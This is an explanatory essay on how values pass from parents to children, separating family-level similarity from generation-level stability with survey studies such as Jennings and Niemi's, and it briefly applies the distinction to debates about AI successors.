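# Values in families and values in populations: weak parent-child correlations, stable societies, and the standard for AI successors

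## What does it mean for values to be preserved from one generation to the next?

Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists study two questions about how values pass from one generation to the next. One is how far children grow up to share their parents' political opinions, religious commitments and personal priorities. The other is how far a society keeps its values as older people die and younger people take their place. The answers can differ, because a country's young people can hold much the same mix of opinions as their elders even when individual children disagree with their own parents.

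Researchers use the word "transmission" in two senses. In *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values*, the political scientists Jennings and Niemi (1966) used it for the passage of a value from parent to child, which they observed by matching high school students with their own parents. *Intergenerational relations and cultural transmission*, a book chapter, uses it for the way values prevalent in one generation pass to the next, so that a culture reproduces itself. A culture could reproduce itself even if children's values were no closer to their own parents' values than to those of other adults.

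### What researchers count as a value

Much survey research on values follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he works in a tradition that treats values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. In *Understanding values*, he adds that values are beliefs tied to feeling, and that they refer to desirable goals that motivate action. Security and tradition are both values in this sense.

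An attitude is narrower than a value. A person who values security, for example, may or may not favour a larger army. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, define attitudes as evaluative judgements and distinguish them from beliefs, which are claims about facts and about causes and effects.

Researchers cannot observe values directly, so they infer them from people's answers. The European Social Survey has used 21 short verbal portraits of imaginary people, each with something that matters to them, such as modesty. Respondents say how much each person is like them. According to documentation from the German research institute GESIS, researchers then infer respondents' own values from the people they see as similar to themselves. The tools for measuring attitudes are simpler. Jennings and Niemi used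 a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate a group such as labor unions from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 for no particular feeling. Researchers sometimes use behaviour to measure commitment. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, Storm and Voas (2012) count how often people go to services, reasoning that this takes time and effort, unlike claiming a religious identity.

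Studies of families mix all of these. Jennings and Niemi grouped party loyalty, views on school prayer and distrust of government together as "political values", and most later work is just as loose. This causes some problems because results depend heavily on which item a study measures. Tamariz and colleagues found that students strongly resembled their parents in religiosity but hardly at all in how much they read. So a claim that children do or do not share their parents' values means little unless we know which values the researcher asked about.

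### Pairs and populations

Parent-child similarity is how close children's values are to those of their own parents. To measure it, researchers must match parents with their own children. Population-level stability is how little the distribution of values in a society changes from one generation to the next, regardless of who holds which values. Researchers can measure it with a separate survey of each generation, without matching families.

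The value distribution is the share of a population at each position on a scale. It is usually summarised by the mean, which is the average position, and the standard deviation, which measures spread, or how far people typically lie from the mean. Both matter because a society can keep the same average while its members move towards the middle or the extremes. The average is also a poor guide to individuals. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that people differ substantially in which values they put first, although most groups, on average, rank the values in a similar order.

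The standard measure for parent-child pairs is the correlation, a number from -1 to 1. At 1, a parent's position relative to other parents exactly predicts the child's position relative to other children. At 0, the parent's position doesn't help predict the child's, at least not linearly. At -1, the order is exactly reversed.

Suppose five parents, each with one child, answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows four ways the children might answer the same question.

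| | Parents | Children: copied | Children: reshuffled | Children: shifted | Children: reshuffled and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Family B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Family C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Family D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Family E | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Correlation with own parent | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
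| Average distance from own parent | | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |

The reshuffled children answer 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2, which are their parents' five answers in a different order. A pollster who surveyed the two generations separately would find no change. The correlation is calculated from each person's distance from the mean of their own generation. These distances are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2 for the parents and 1, -2, 0, 2 and -1 for the children. Multiplying the two distances within each family gives -2, 2, 0, 2 and -2, which add up to zero. The correlation is therefore zero, and a parent's answer does not help predict the child's.

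The shifted children answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, each two points above their parent. Their mean is now 5, so their distances from it are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, the same as their parents' distances from the parents' mean. Multiplying each child's distance by the parent's gives 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which sum to 10. Dividing by the largest sum these two spreads allow, also 10, gives a correlation of 1. Yet the whole population has moved, and no one in the younger generation holds the two lowest positions. The correlation doesn't register this move because the calculation uses each child's distance from the children's own average.

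A change in spread can also leave the correlation unchanged. If the five children had answered 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, the correlation would again be 1 and the mean would still be 3, but the spread would have halved.

The overlap between two distributions also gives a single figure for population-level stability. The overlap is 100 percent in the reshuffled case and 60 percent in the shifted case, where the two generations share only positions 3, 4 and 5. *A New Way to Look at the Data* applies this kind of measure to survey answers from people of different ages and finds an average overlap of 96 percent. The lowest overlap, 65 percent, is for the value of stimulation, between people born in 1946 or earlier and people born after 1990. Comparing age groups in this way cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of belonging to a new generation, so it gives at best a rough measure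 of stability.

### Relative position and actual distance

In the bottom row of the table, the shifted children are on average 2 points away from their parents despite a perfect correlation, while the reshuffled children, with a correlation of zero, are only 1.6 points away. Correlation measures relative position and agreement measures actual distance, so the two can rank the same families in opposite order.

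Jennings and Niemi noted that if students score higher than their parents across the board but keep the same ranking, the correlation may be high with very little perfect agreement. They still preferred correlations to the percentage of pairs who give the same answer. In that percentage, a near miss counts the same as a flat contradiction, and the result depends on how many categories the researcher uses. When they measured party loyalty in seven categories, from strong Democrat to strong Republican, a third of the students matched their parent exactly. With three categories (Democrat, Independent, Republican), 59 percent of the same students did. The rank correlation they used, tau-b, was about .47 either way.

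Some measures register distance as well as rank. In *Politics Across Generations*, Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2001) mention the intraclass correlation, which captures absolute similarity, whereas the ordinary correlation captures relative similarity. For the shifted families above, the usual version of the intraclass correlation is about 0.43, while the ordinary correlation is 1. Jennings and colleagues checked their results with both measures, and the basic findings held. The choice of measure therefore need not matter as much in real families as it does in the invented example, but readers still need to know which one a study used.

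Percentages can also mislead. The polling organisation Pew Research Center interviewed 1,811 American teenagers, each along with a parent. Of the parents who called religion "not too" or "not at all" important in their lives, 80 percent had a teenager who felt the same; of those who called it "very important", 45 percent did. A match is easier in the first group, which combines two answers, than in the second, which has only one. A general drift away from religion would also widen the gap whatever the parents did. The gap therefore does not show that nonreligious parents are better at passing on their outlook.

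Neither kind of measure shows why values are similar. Jennings and Niemi warned that parents and children may agree because the same outside influences reach both. Transmission is therefore only one possible explanation for similarity.

### All four combinations occur

Similarity between parents and children can be high or low in either a stable or a shifting population, which gives the four columns of children in the table. The one logical link between the two is that the distribution of values could not change if every child agreed exactly with its parents and all families were the same size. A perfect correlation does not guarantee a stable distribution, and we cannot infer from a stable distribution who agrees with whom. Real data never reach the extremes, so "high" here means a correlation around .5 or .6, and "low" means one not far above zero.

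Two generations can have similar attitudes overall even when children resemble their own parents only weakly. In the spring of 1965, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed a national sample of 1,669 American high school seniors and at least one parent of most of them. Jennings and Niemi compared how warmly students and parents rated eight social groups, including Catholics and big business, on a 100-point scale. The two generations' mean ratings differed by 2.2 points on average and by 5 at most, and the spreads were also very similar. But students' ratings correlated only weakly with those of their own parents. The correlation was .12 for big business, even though parents gave it a mean of 64 and students 63, and .36 for Catholics, the highest of the eight. Careless or unstable answers probably lowered these correlations somewhat, but children copying their parents' scores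 plainly does not explain why the two generations were so similar.

*Low similarity, shifting population.* The same interviews included five questions about trust in the national government, which Jennings and Niemi combined into a six-step scale of political cynicism. 21 percent of the parents and 5 percent of the students were at the most cynical step. Parents' scores were also only weakly correlated with their own children's (tau-b = .12). The difference between the generations may not have been lasting. Jennings and Niemi suspected that school had sheltered the students from the realities of politics, and they expected the students to become more cynical once they entered adult life.

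*High similarity, shifting population.* Storm and Voas used a 2008 survey that asked nearly 60,000 people in 40 countries how often they attended religious services and how often their parents had attended during the respondent's childhood. People whose parents went often tended to go often themselves, and the association was very strong. Still, 46.5 percent attended less than their parents had, only 21.9 percent attended more, and mean attendance fell from 4.56 to 3.66 on a scale from 0 to 10. The fall came mostly from many people being slightly less observant than their parents, a milder form of the pattern in the table's shifted column. Because one person answered for both generations, some of the resemblance may come from how respondents remembered their parents' attendance.

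Storm and Voas also found that the link between parents' and children's attendance was about as strong among respondents under 30 as among those over 60. But *Transmission of Religiosity Across Generations*, which draws on 8,341 parent-child pairs followed between 1971 and 2016, finds that parents passed on religious intensity less strongly to baby-boom children than to the cohort before them.

Children can closely resemble their parents in a population whose values are also stable. Tamariz and colleagues surveyed students at one Australian university, who recruited parents, grandparents and friends. The correlation between students and parents in religiosity was .59, and on each question the different groups of relatives gave broadly similar distributions of answers. Because the students recruited their own relatives, and many recruited nobody, the study illustrates this pattern better than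 it represents Australia as a whole.

Many cases fall between these types. In the 1965 interviews, the party loyalties of students and their parents had an ordinary correlation of .59, and the ratio of Democrats to Republicans was almost the same in both groups. However, 36 percent of students were Independents, compared with 24 percent of parents. Whether that population counts as stable depends on whether one cares about the balance between the parties or the share of people attached to any party.

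The two quantities can also change independently over time. By 1997 the 1965 students had become parents themselves, and the Michigan researchers surveyed their children. The overall distribution of answers had changed substantially on many questions since the 1960s, but Jennings and colleagues found that the new parents and children resembled each other about as much as the earlier pairs had.

The distinction matters to the debate about AI successors, which are AI systems that take over roles and influence now held by humans. Both people who welcome such successors and people who fear them compare them to children. The claim that children differ from their parents can mean that particular children hold different values from their own parents, which may leave a society's mix of values unchanged, or that a generation as a whole holds different values from its parents' generation. Anyone who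 relies on the comparison has to say which of these they mean, because evidence for one does not establish the other.

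## What did studies find when they measured both on the same families?

In the early 1960s, most accounts of how people acquire their political views, a process called political socialization, treated the family as the most important influence, as Herbert Hyman had in *Political Socialization* (1959). The evidence was thin except on party loyalty, and much of it relied on what people remembered about their parents. In a 1965 report on elementary school children, Robert Hess and Judith Torney concluded that the public school mattered most. They thought families mainly reinforced attitudes that almost everyone held, such as attachment to the country, and passed on their own particular views in only a few areas.

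Jennings and Niemi took up the dispute by asking both generations directly. They presented their results at a conference in 1966 and published them in 1968. They reported both the averages for each generation and the correlations within families, so readers can directly compare population-level stability with parent-child similarity.

### The 1965 interviews

The Michigan researchers drew their 1,669 high school seniors from 97 public and private schools. They picked each student's mother or father at random and interviewed that parent separately. They tried to interview both parents for a random third of the students. They reached 1,992 parents in all, including at least one parent for 94 percent of the students.

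High school seniors suited the question well. Most were about to leave home, so their parents had little political teaching left to do, and few had any experience of politics as adults. The results don't cover the estimated 26 percent of the age group who had already dropped out of school.

The ratings of social groups gave the sharpest contrast. The table shows six of the eight groups, with both the ordinary parent-child correlation and the rank correlation tau-b, because Jennings and Niemi used tau-b for most of their other questions and it tends to be lower on the same answers.

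| Group rated, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) | Parents' mean | Students' mean | Correlation with own parent | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southerners | 66 | 62 | .30 | .22 |
| Labor unions | 60 | 60 | .28 | .22 |
| Jews | 67 | 63 | .22 | .18 |
| White people | 84 | 83 | .19 | .19 |
| Protestants | 84 | 79 | .15 | .13 |
| Big business | 64 | 63 | .12 | .08 |

For the other two groups, Catholics and Black Americans, the correlations were .36 and .26.

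Because the two generations' ratings were about equally spread out, the correlation is roughly the fraction of a difference between parents that appears, on average, between their children. If one parent rated big business at 90 and another at 30, their children would be only about 7 points apart on average. The same gap between parents on labor unions would correspond to about 17 points between their children. Parents' ratings account for about 1 percent of the variance in students' ratings of big business and about 13 percent for Catholics. The average student nonetheless gave big business almost exactly the same rating as the average parent.

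Jennings and Niemi called this contrast "rather startling". Comparing students with their own parents ruled out the simplest explanation for such similar averages, that students had picked up their parents' opinions. The averages were also closer than the researchers had expected. They thought students would rate Southerners lower than their parents did, and the students did so by a small margin, but the researchers were surprised to find almost no difference in the ratings of Black Americans.

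They offered a partial explanation for why some correlations were lower than others. White people and Protestants were such broad categories in the America of 1965 that many respondents may not have thought of them as groups, and big business may have been too remote, so parents would have had little reason to express a view on any of them. Belonging to a group made a clear difference only for Southerners, with a tau-b of .25 among Southern families and .14 among the rest. These explanations apply to the parent-child pairs and don't explain why the averages matched.

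### Issues and cynicism

The researchers also asked about four policy issues. The generations were less alike on these, though majorities of both thought the federal government should see to it that Black and white children attended the same schools, and majorities of both approved of prayer in public schools. Students were somewhat more likely to support federal action and somewhat less likely to approve of prayer, with gaps of at most 10 percentage points on integration and 14 on prayer. Tau-b between students' answers and their own parents' answers was .34 for integration and .29 for prayer.

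The family link almost disappeared on the other two issues. The correlation was .13 on whether a legally elected Communist should be allowed to take office, and .05 on whether someone should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion. At .05, knowing a parent's answer barely helps predict the child's. Students were slightly more tolerant than parents, again with gaps of no more than 14 points. A 14-point gap could swing a referendum, so "similar" describes the generations more loosely here than it does for the group ratings.

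Jennings and Niemi suspected that families discussed integration and school prayer at home but rarely discussed the rights of Communists and atheists. They doubted that correlations on any other disputed issue would be much higher than for integration and prayer. Religion followed the same pattern, with 74 percent of pairs sharing a denomination but a tau-b of only .30 on whether the Bible is literally God's word, even though both generations tended to view the Bible with awe.

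Jennings and Niemi found only a weak correlation between parents' and children's political cynicism, with a tau-b of .12. They had expected a strong one, because earlier research had found that children form sweeping judgements about authority very young, before school, friends or the media have had much time to influence them. Of the students whose parents were at the least cynical step of the scale, 25 percent were at that step too, compared with 12 percent of the students whose parents were the most cynical and 17 percent of all students.

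The generations also differed on this scale. About three-fifths of parents were more cynical than their own child, and only about a fifth were less cynical.

### What did not explain the weak correlations

The interviews gave little evidence that rebellion explained the differences between students and their parents. Only 38 percent of the students reported an important disagreement with their parents, and fewer than 15 percent of those said it concerned politics or society. Probably neither the students nor their parents had noticed most of the differences.

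The character of the family didn't seem to matter in 1966 either. Jennings and Niemi expected more agreement where children felt close to their parents, where discipline was neither harsh nor lax, and where the family took an interest in politics, but they found none of these patterns. Daughters resembled mothers no more consistently than sons resembled fathers. No coefficient relating agreement to the measures of political interest and discussion rose above .08. If children got their opinions mainly from their parents, one would expect more agreement in homes where people talked about politics.

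### Parallel opinions or inherited ones?

In *Political Socialization in the American Family* (1972), the sociologist R. W. Connell re-examined the evidence from studies like this one and argued that the two generations may have formed similar opinions in parallel, rather than the younger inheriting them from the older.

This would account for the group ratings. If parents had no influence on how their children see big business, but both generations heard the same news, lived with the same companies and formed the same general impression of them, the two generations' average ratings would match. A child would still resemble its own parent no more than it resembles other adults. Members of a family also usually share a region, a religion and a social class, which would produce a small positive correlation without any teaching at home. The argument works less well for party loyalty, where the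 correlation of .59 is hard to explain without some direct influence.

The parallel account also covers cases where the generations diverge. If two generations form opinions from their surroundings, how much they agree should depend on how similar those surroundings are. The seniors of 1965 had learned about government largely in school, from a curriculum that Jennings and Niemi described as full of ritual support for the system. Their parents had lived under that government as adults, so we would expect a gap in cynicism between them.

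Others doubted that there was so much agreement to explain. *Political Socialization and Intergenerational Stability in Political Attitudes* (1975), a research note that cites Connell, called agreement between generations one of the field's "poorly documented but widely accepted generalizations". This generalization could refer to families or to whole generations. The 1965 results count against it for families but largely support it for whole generations, with cynicism as the main exception.

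Later family studies found more evidence of parental influence. Dalton, in *Reassessing Parental Socialization*, reanalysed the 1965 interviews, correcting for unreliable answers, and found substantial family agreement on matters besides party. Other studies, which Jennings and colleagues summarise, found that children's politics reflected their parents' politics much more than their parents' social and economic position. This is evidence against one version of the parallel account, in which parents and children resemble each other only because they belong to the same class. But Connell's point about averages still holds, because a higher correlation within families doesn't explain why two whole generations should have the same mean.

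### A third generation

In the most direct test, the Michigan researchers returned to the same families, interviewing the class of 1965 again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. Of the original 1,669 students, 935 took part every time. The researchers also interviewed parents in 1965, 1973 and 1982, which left 636 complete parent-child pairs. In 1997 they sent questionnaires to all the former students' children aged 15 or over and got usable answers from 768 of 1,435. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers circulated their analysis as working papers in 1999 and 2001 and published it in 2009.

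One purpose was to find out whether the 1965 results were peculiar to their time. The original students came of age during the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, and some scholars thought other generations would resemble their parents more closely. Jennings and colleagues noted in the 1999 version that some partial replications had not supported this idea, but a thorough test required new pairs of parents and children.

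They report regression coefficients, with answers measured on scales from 0 to 1. A coefficient of .50 means that if two parents from different families are 0.10 apart, their children are on average 0.05 apart. They preferred this measure to the correlation because it is less sensitive to changes in how spread out the answers are. To keep ages similar, they compared the students of 1965, who were about 18, with the 203 children who were between 16 and 20 in 1997.

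| Measure | 1965 students and their parents | 1997 teenagers and their parents |
|---|---|---|
| Party loyalty | .56 | .51 |
| Presidential vote choice | .58 | .56 |
| Big business compared with labor unions | .07 | .27 |
| Federal role in school integration | .35 | .11 |
| Prayer in schools | .35 | .39 |
| Tolerance of nonconformists | .13 | .23 |
| Trust in government | .18 | .09 |
| Interest in politics | .11 | .20 |
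| Church attendance | .41 | .61 |
| View of the Bible | .39 | .58 |

The ten coefficients average .31 in the first column and about .36 in the second, so families in the 1990s reproduced their values at least as well as families in the 1960s. Some individual coefficients changed more: the one for school integration dropped sharply, while parents and children became much more alike in their attitudes to business and labor. Jennings and colleagues attribute both changes to politics, since integration was no longer central to national debate and the choice between business and labor had come to divide Americans more. The 1997 sample included few young pairs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Among children in their mid-twenties, only the difference on business and labor between the two sets of families was statistically significant.

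The rates were similar even though, according to the paper, the overall distributions had changed substantially on many of the measures. Trust in government changed the most, falling sharply from a relatively high level in the 1960s. Over the same period, the link between parents' trust and their children's was weak, at .18 in 1965, .02 in 1973 and .03 in 1982. The paper doesn't print the distributions, so it is better evidence for the general claim than for any measure-by-measure comparison.

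The interviews also tested an idea Jennings and Niemi had in 1966, that children might come to resemble their parents later, once they had jobs and families of their own. By 1997 the former students were about 50, slightly older than their parents had been on average in 1965, so any late resemblance should have appeared. Instead, the link between the parents' answers in 1965 and the children's current answers had weakened, from .56 to .23 for party loyalty and from .35 to .08 for school integration. Political knowledge was the exception, at .45 in both years.

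Studies that measure both are still uncommon. A recent one is the survey of Australian students by Tamariz and colleagues, though its sample is much less representative. Other recent work measures only the parent-child pairs. For example, Van Ditmars (2023), in *Political socialization, political gender gaps and the intergenerational transmission of left-right ideology*, extends the study of families from party preferences to left-right positions in two European multiparty systems. This seems a sensible extension, since the coefficient for liberal or conservative ideology among the teenagers in the 1997 American families was .53, about as high as the one for party.

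### Do the later results answer Connell?

With three generations of data, Jennings and colleagues looked again at whether some parents pass on more than others, this time combining parents' political activity with the amount of political talk at home. In 1965 the coefficient for party loyalty was .68 in the most political families and .39 in the least. In 1997 the figures were .75 and .06. Jennings and Niemi had reached a different answer in 1966, when they tested each measure of political interest separately against an index of agreement. The gap between families is hard to explain if parents and children agree only because they live in the same society, since unpolitical families live in that society too.

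The parent-child coefficients also differed sharply with how steady the parents' own views were. On school prayer in 1965, the coefficient was .59 for parents whose answers never changed between interviews and -.09 for those whose answers changed most. In 1997 it was .56 and .05. Jennings and colleagues infer that children learn from clear and consistent signals. That may be right, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. They measured the first parents' steadiness from interviews held between 1965 and 1982, mostly after the children had left home. Also, if a parent gives a different answer each time, those answers will correlate poorly with anyone's, including those of people who merely share the same surroundings. Unsteady parents would therefore have low coefficients whether children inherited their views from them or formed them separately in the same surroundings.

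Better evidence of inheritance comes from the children's answers after they left home. Students who shared their parent's party loyalty in 1965 changed less over the next eight years. Their answers in 1965 and 1973 correlated at .55, compared with .32 for students whose loyalty had differed from their parent's. For school prayer the figures were .38 and .15. The pattern remained after statistical controls for education and similar characteristics. Views that matched a parent's seem to have been more firmly held, at least on party, race and religion. On several other measures, including trust in government and the comparison of business with labor, students who had agreed with their parent did not change less than those who had disagreed.

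School integration in 1965 was an exception to the rule that political homes produce more agreement. The coefficient was .24 in the most political families and .52 in the least. Students generally supported integration more than their parents did, and those from political homes moved furthest from their parents. Jennings and colleagues think that growing up with politics made these students more attentive to the civil rights movement. Frequent political talk at home can therefore weaken parents' influence on a particular issue when opinion in the wider society is moving away from their view.

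Each explanation fits some of these results. Parents appear to pass on party and religion, and to do so more effectively when they care about the subject. On most of the group ratings and the more abstract issues, parents and children resemble each other too little for inheritance to explain the match between generations, and Connell's explanation fits better. Jennings and colleagues raise a possibility that combines the two. Parents may hand down a few basic loyalties, which each generation then uses to work out its own response to new issues. Parents and children would then form their opinions on a new issue in parallel, starting from the same loyalties. Their data could not show how often this happens.

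## How much of the contrast comes from the way similarity is measured?

The weak correlations and matching averages of 1965 come from the same answers, but careless answers weaken a correlation while hardly moving an average, so families may have agreed more than the correlations suggest. Research on personal values can instead overstate agreement, because it often compares a parent's whole set of priorities with the child's, and on that measure even strangers look alike. Group averages can also mislead, since they may stay close from one generation to the next even when individuals inherit very little.

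### Unreliable answers

If someone rates big business from 0 to 100 today and again next month, the two numbers will often differ even if the person's opinion hasn't changed, because people guess, hurry or misread the question. A question's reliability is the share of the variance in its answers (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from lasting differences between people. It ranges from 0, when the answers differ only because of random error, to 1, when they contain no random error.

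Suppose people's real opinions have a variance of 6 in each generation and random error adds another 4. Their answers then have a variance of 10 and a reliability of .6. Because both generations have the same variance, the parent-child correlation is the covariance divided by that variance. The covariance is the average product of the parent's and the child's distances from their own generation's mean. Random error adds nothing to it, because a parent's errors are unrelated to their child's. If the covariance is 3, real opinions correlate at 3/6, or .50, but the answers correlate at only 3/10, or .30.

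Researchers can undo this if they know how reliable both sets of answers are:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of parents' answers × reliability of children's answers)

With an observed correlation of .30 and two reliabilities of .6, the result is .30 ÷ √(.6 × .6) = .50.

The same errors barely affect a group's average, because ratings that are too high and ratings that are too low mostly cancel out. If random error typically moved each student's rating by 15 points, it would typically move the average for all 1,669 students by 15 ÷ √1,669, or about 0.4 points.

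Some errors don't cancel out in an average. Respondents with no view of big business can answer 50, the middle of the scale, and when people in both generations do this, the two averages look more alike. If two-fifths of each generation had answered this way, the average gap of 2.2 points that Jennings and Niemi found would imply a gap of about 3.7 points among everyone else, which is still small on a 100-point scale.

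Dalton made this kind of correction in his 1980 reanalysis, which found substantial family agreement on matters besides party. His method, LISREL, takes the answers to several questions on one subject and treats what they have in common as the underlying opinion and the rest as error. It then estimates how closely the underlying opinions of parents and children match.

Jennings and colleagues later applied Dalton's approach to the families in their own study. They treated party loyalty and presidential vote as two signs of one partisan outlook, and church attendance and view of the Bible as two signs of religiosity. For racial attitudes in 1965, they combined ratings of white and Black people with opinions on school integration. The links between parents and children grew stronger, as they had expected. The links for party and religion were still stronger than those for most other subjects,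 but the link for racial attitudes rose especially sharply and reached a similar level. The uncorrected coefficient of .35 for school integration therefore seems to understate how similar parents' and children's racial attitudes were.

Most Americans have been asked about their party many times and know their answer, but they may make up a rating of big business on the spot. Some of the difference between a correlation of .59 and one of .12 may therefore come from the questions rather than from what parents teach.

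The correction can also overstate how similar parents and children are. A score that combines several questions measures something broader than any one of them, so a parent and child can share a general outlook on race and still disagree about school integration. The method also assumes that people have a stable opinion even when their answers vary. The political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on some survey questions, and he called their replies "nonattitudes". A parent who has no opinion of big business can't pass one on, so a correction that raises the correlation on that subject describes, at best, the families that do have an opinion.

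### Strangers who look alike

Psychologists who study personal values often measure similarity one family at a time. They correlate a parent's scores on several values with the child's, rather than correlating parents with children on one value across all families. The result shows whether the two people put their values in a similar order, with similar gaps between them. A person's set of scores is called a profile.

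*Parent-Child Value Similarity in Families with Young Children* (Döring, Makarova and colleagues, 2017) used profiles made up of Schwartz's four broad groups of values. Children ranked 20 captioned pictures, and their parents answered the 21 verbal portraits from the European Social Survey. The table shows average scores for three populations, with 0 set at each person's own average across all the items. The adult figures come from the survey's Swiss sample, which includes people aged 15 and over.

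| | Swiss adults | Swiss children aged 7 to 9 | German children aged 6 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (helping and caring for others) | .57 | .48 | .37 |
| Openness to change (independence, excitement, pleasure) | -.04 | .03 | .00 |
| Conservation (tradition, conformity, security) | -.08 | .02 | .05 |
| Self-enhancement (power and achievement) | -.53 | -.54 | -.44 |

The first two columns correlate at about .98. The first and third correlate at about .97, although the adults and the children live in different countries. All three populations put caring for others first and power and achievement last, and those two values largely determine the correlation. Individuals vary more than averages do, but most follow the same broad order, so a Swiss parent's profile will usually be fairly similar to that of a randomly chosen Swiss child.

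The ordinary correlation across families doesn't have this problem, because it isn't affected by what a whole generation has in common. If researchers match parents at random with other children in the sample, the correlation will be close to zero. Random pairs will look similar only if researchers compare profiles or choose children from the parent's own region or social group. The correlations from 1965 therefore don't need correcting for a culture that all Americans shared, although they may still be higher because family members shared a region or religion.

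Profile studies use the similarity of random pairs as a baseline, and any similarity above it is specific to the family. *Parent-Child Value Similarity* (Boehnke, Hadjar and Baier, 2007) examines the role of the Zeitgeist, the general climate of values at a given time. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a test that Boehnke devised. For each child, he randomly picked an unrelated mother, an unrelated father and another unrelated child, combined their scores, and checked how well the result predicted the child's values. The combined score predicted them as well as the child's own mother's score did and better than the father's. Averaging three people removes some of the random error in a single parent's answers, so the result doesn't show that one stranger would predict a child's values as well as the mother does.

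Researchers can also subtract the country's average profile from each person's. Suppose a Swiss father scores .37 on self-transcendence and -.33 on self-enhancement, and matches the national average on the other two values. His profile correlates almost perfectly with the national one. Subtracting the national profile leaves -.20 for self-transcendence and +.20 for self-enhancement, because he cares a little less about helping others than most Swiss people do and a little more about getting ahead. Researchers can then check whether his child differs from the average in the same way.

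In 261 Swiss families, Döring and colleagues found an average parent-child similarity of .53 before subtracting the national profile and .09 afterwards. In 157 German families, it fell from .46 to .06. The similarity between the Swiss children's profiles and the national profile was .80, so on this measure the children were closer to the average person in Switzerland than to their parents.

The figures of .09 and .06 are rough because Döring and colleagues subtracted the national profile from the parents' scores but not from the children's. The father in the example would get a score of nearly -1 with a typical Swiss child, and a father who leaned the other way would get nearly +1, regardless of what either had taught at home. Across many families these scores tend to cancel out, pushing the average towards zero. The uneven subtraction may also explain part of the study's main finding, that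 parents who want their children to be caring rather than ambitious have children more similar to themselves, because such parents probably lean in the same direction as the typical child.

Young children's answers are also unstable. Döring and colleagues cite a study in which 8- to 11-year-olds' scores correlated at .25 to .63 with their own scores a year later. Some of that instability is real change, but random error probably lowered the similarity figures too. Even doubling the Swiss figure to allow for both problems would give only .18, about a third of the original .53.

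Parents may have a large influence on their children even when the similarity score is low after subtraction. For example, nearly all parents in France teach their children French, so a measure that subtracted the national average would find almost no similarity specific to the family, even though the parents did much of the teaching. Döring and colleagues similarly argue that parents pass on their society's values along with their own particular ones. Comparing with random pairs and subtracting the average both measure how much more a child resembles its own parents than other adults, but not where the child learned what they all share.

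The result also depends on how alike people in a country are. *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures* (Barni, Knafo and colleagues, 2014) compared 212 pairs of mothers and adolescents in northern Italy with 222 Jewish and Arab pairs in Israel. In Italy, where people's values were more uniform, mothers and adolescents were similar mostly because both resembled the national average. In Israel, some similarity remained after the researchers adjusted for average profiles, especially among Arab families. These mothers and children shared values that set them apart from other people in the country. Some of those values may be common to the wider Arab community rather than particular to the family, and subtracting the Arab average instead of the national one would remove that part of the similarity.

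More recently, *Family Influence or Zeitgeist?* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,055 real parent-child pairs in China with random pairs. Here too, the real pairs were significantly more alike, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site. Among children entering adulthood, the similarity specific to the family was weaker for some values, including achievement, and the children's priorities followed the general climate more closely. With over a thousand pairs, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so this result is better evidence that families have some influence than that they have a large one.

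### Averages that stand in for individuals

The correlation of .98 is between the average values of Swiss adults and those of Swiss children. The same parents and children were far less alike when compared within each family, so the correlation doesn't show that Swiss parents pass on their values almost perfectly.

The sociologist William Robinson described this mistake in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). In the 1930 American census, he found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203 for individuals, .773 when he used percentages for whole states, and .946 for nine large regions. People born abroad were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (a correlation of .118), but states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (-.526). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where most people could read.

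Averages can exaggerate inheritance in the same way. Suppose differences between regions make up 10 percent of the variance in some value and carry over completely to the next generation, while within each region, children are no more like their own parents than like anyone else's. The correlation across all families is then .10. But if a researcher averages the answers of 100 families in each region, the correlation between the parents' regional averages and the children's is about .92. Averaging preserves the differences between regions and removes nearly all the differences between families within a region, which parents did not pass on to their children.

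The 1965 interviews contain a real example. Parents' average ratings of the six social groups in the previous section correlate with students' average ratings at .98. For the same groups, students' individual ratings correlate with their own parents' ratings at only .12 to .30. The high figure shows that both generations ranked the groups in much the same order, but it doesn't show who inherited an opinion from whom.

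Unreliable measurement is also at issue in a dispute over social status. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), the economic historian Gregory Clark followed rare surnames through elite groups, such as university students and doctors, over many generations. He concluded that families keep their status at a rate of about .7 to .8 per generation, well above what most studies of individual parents and children find. He argued that a person's income or education is an unreliable sign of the family's underlying status, and that averaging over everyone with the same surname corrects for this unreliability.

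Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan objected in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (2018) that surname averages measure how slowly differences between groups fade, which can differ greatly from how closely individual children follow their parents. Averaging removes random error, as Clark claimed, but it also removes real differences among people who share a surname. If those people also share an ethnic background or a history of discrimination, their average status may persist for reasons that have little to do with what each parent passes on. Averaging values over a region or a church likewise can't replace the correction for unreliable answers.

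### What remains of the contrast

The later interviews with the class of 1965 make it possible to estimate how much family agreement could have been hidden by random error. Jennings and colleagues reported regression coefficients, which simplifies the correction. Random error in the child's answer makes a coefficient less precise but doesn't pull it towards zero, so the observed coefficient only needs to be divided by the reliability of the parent's answer.

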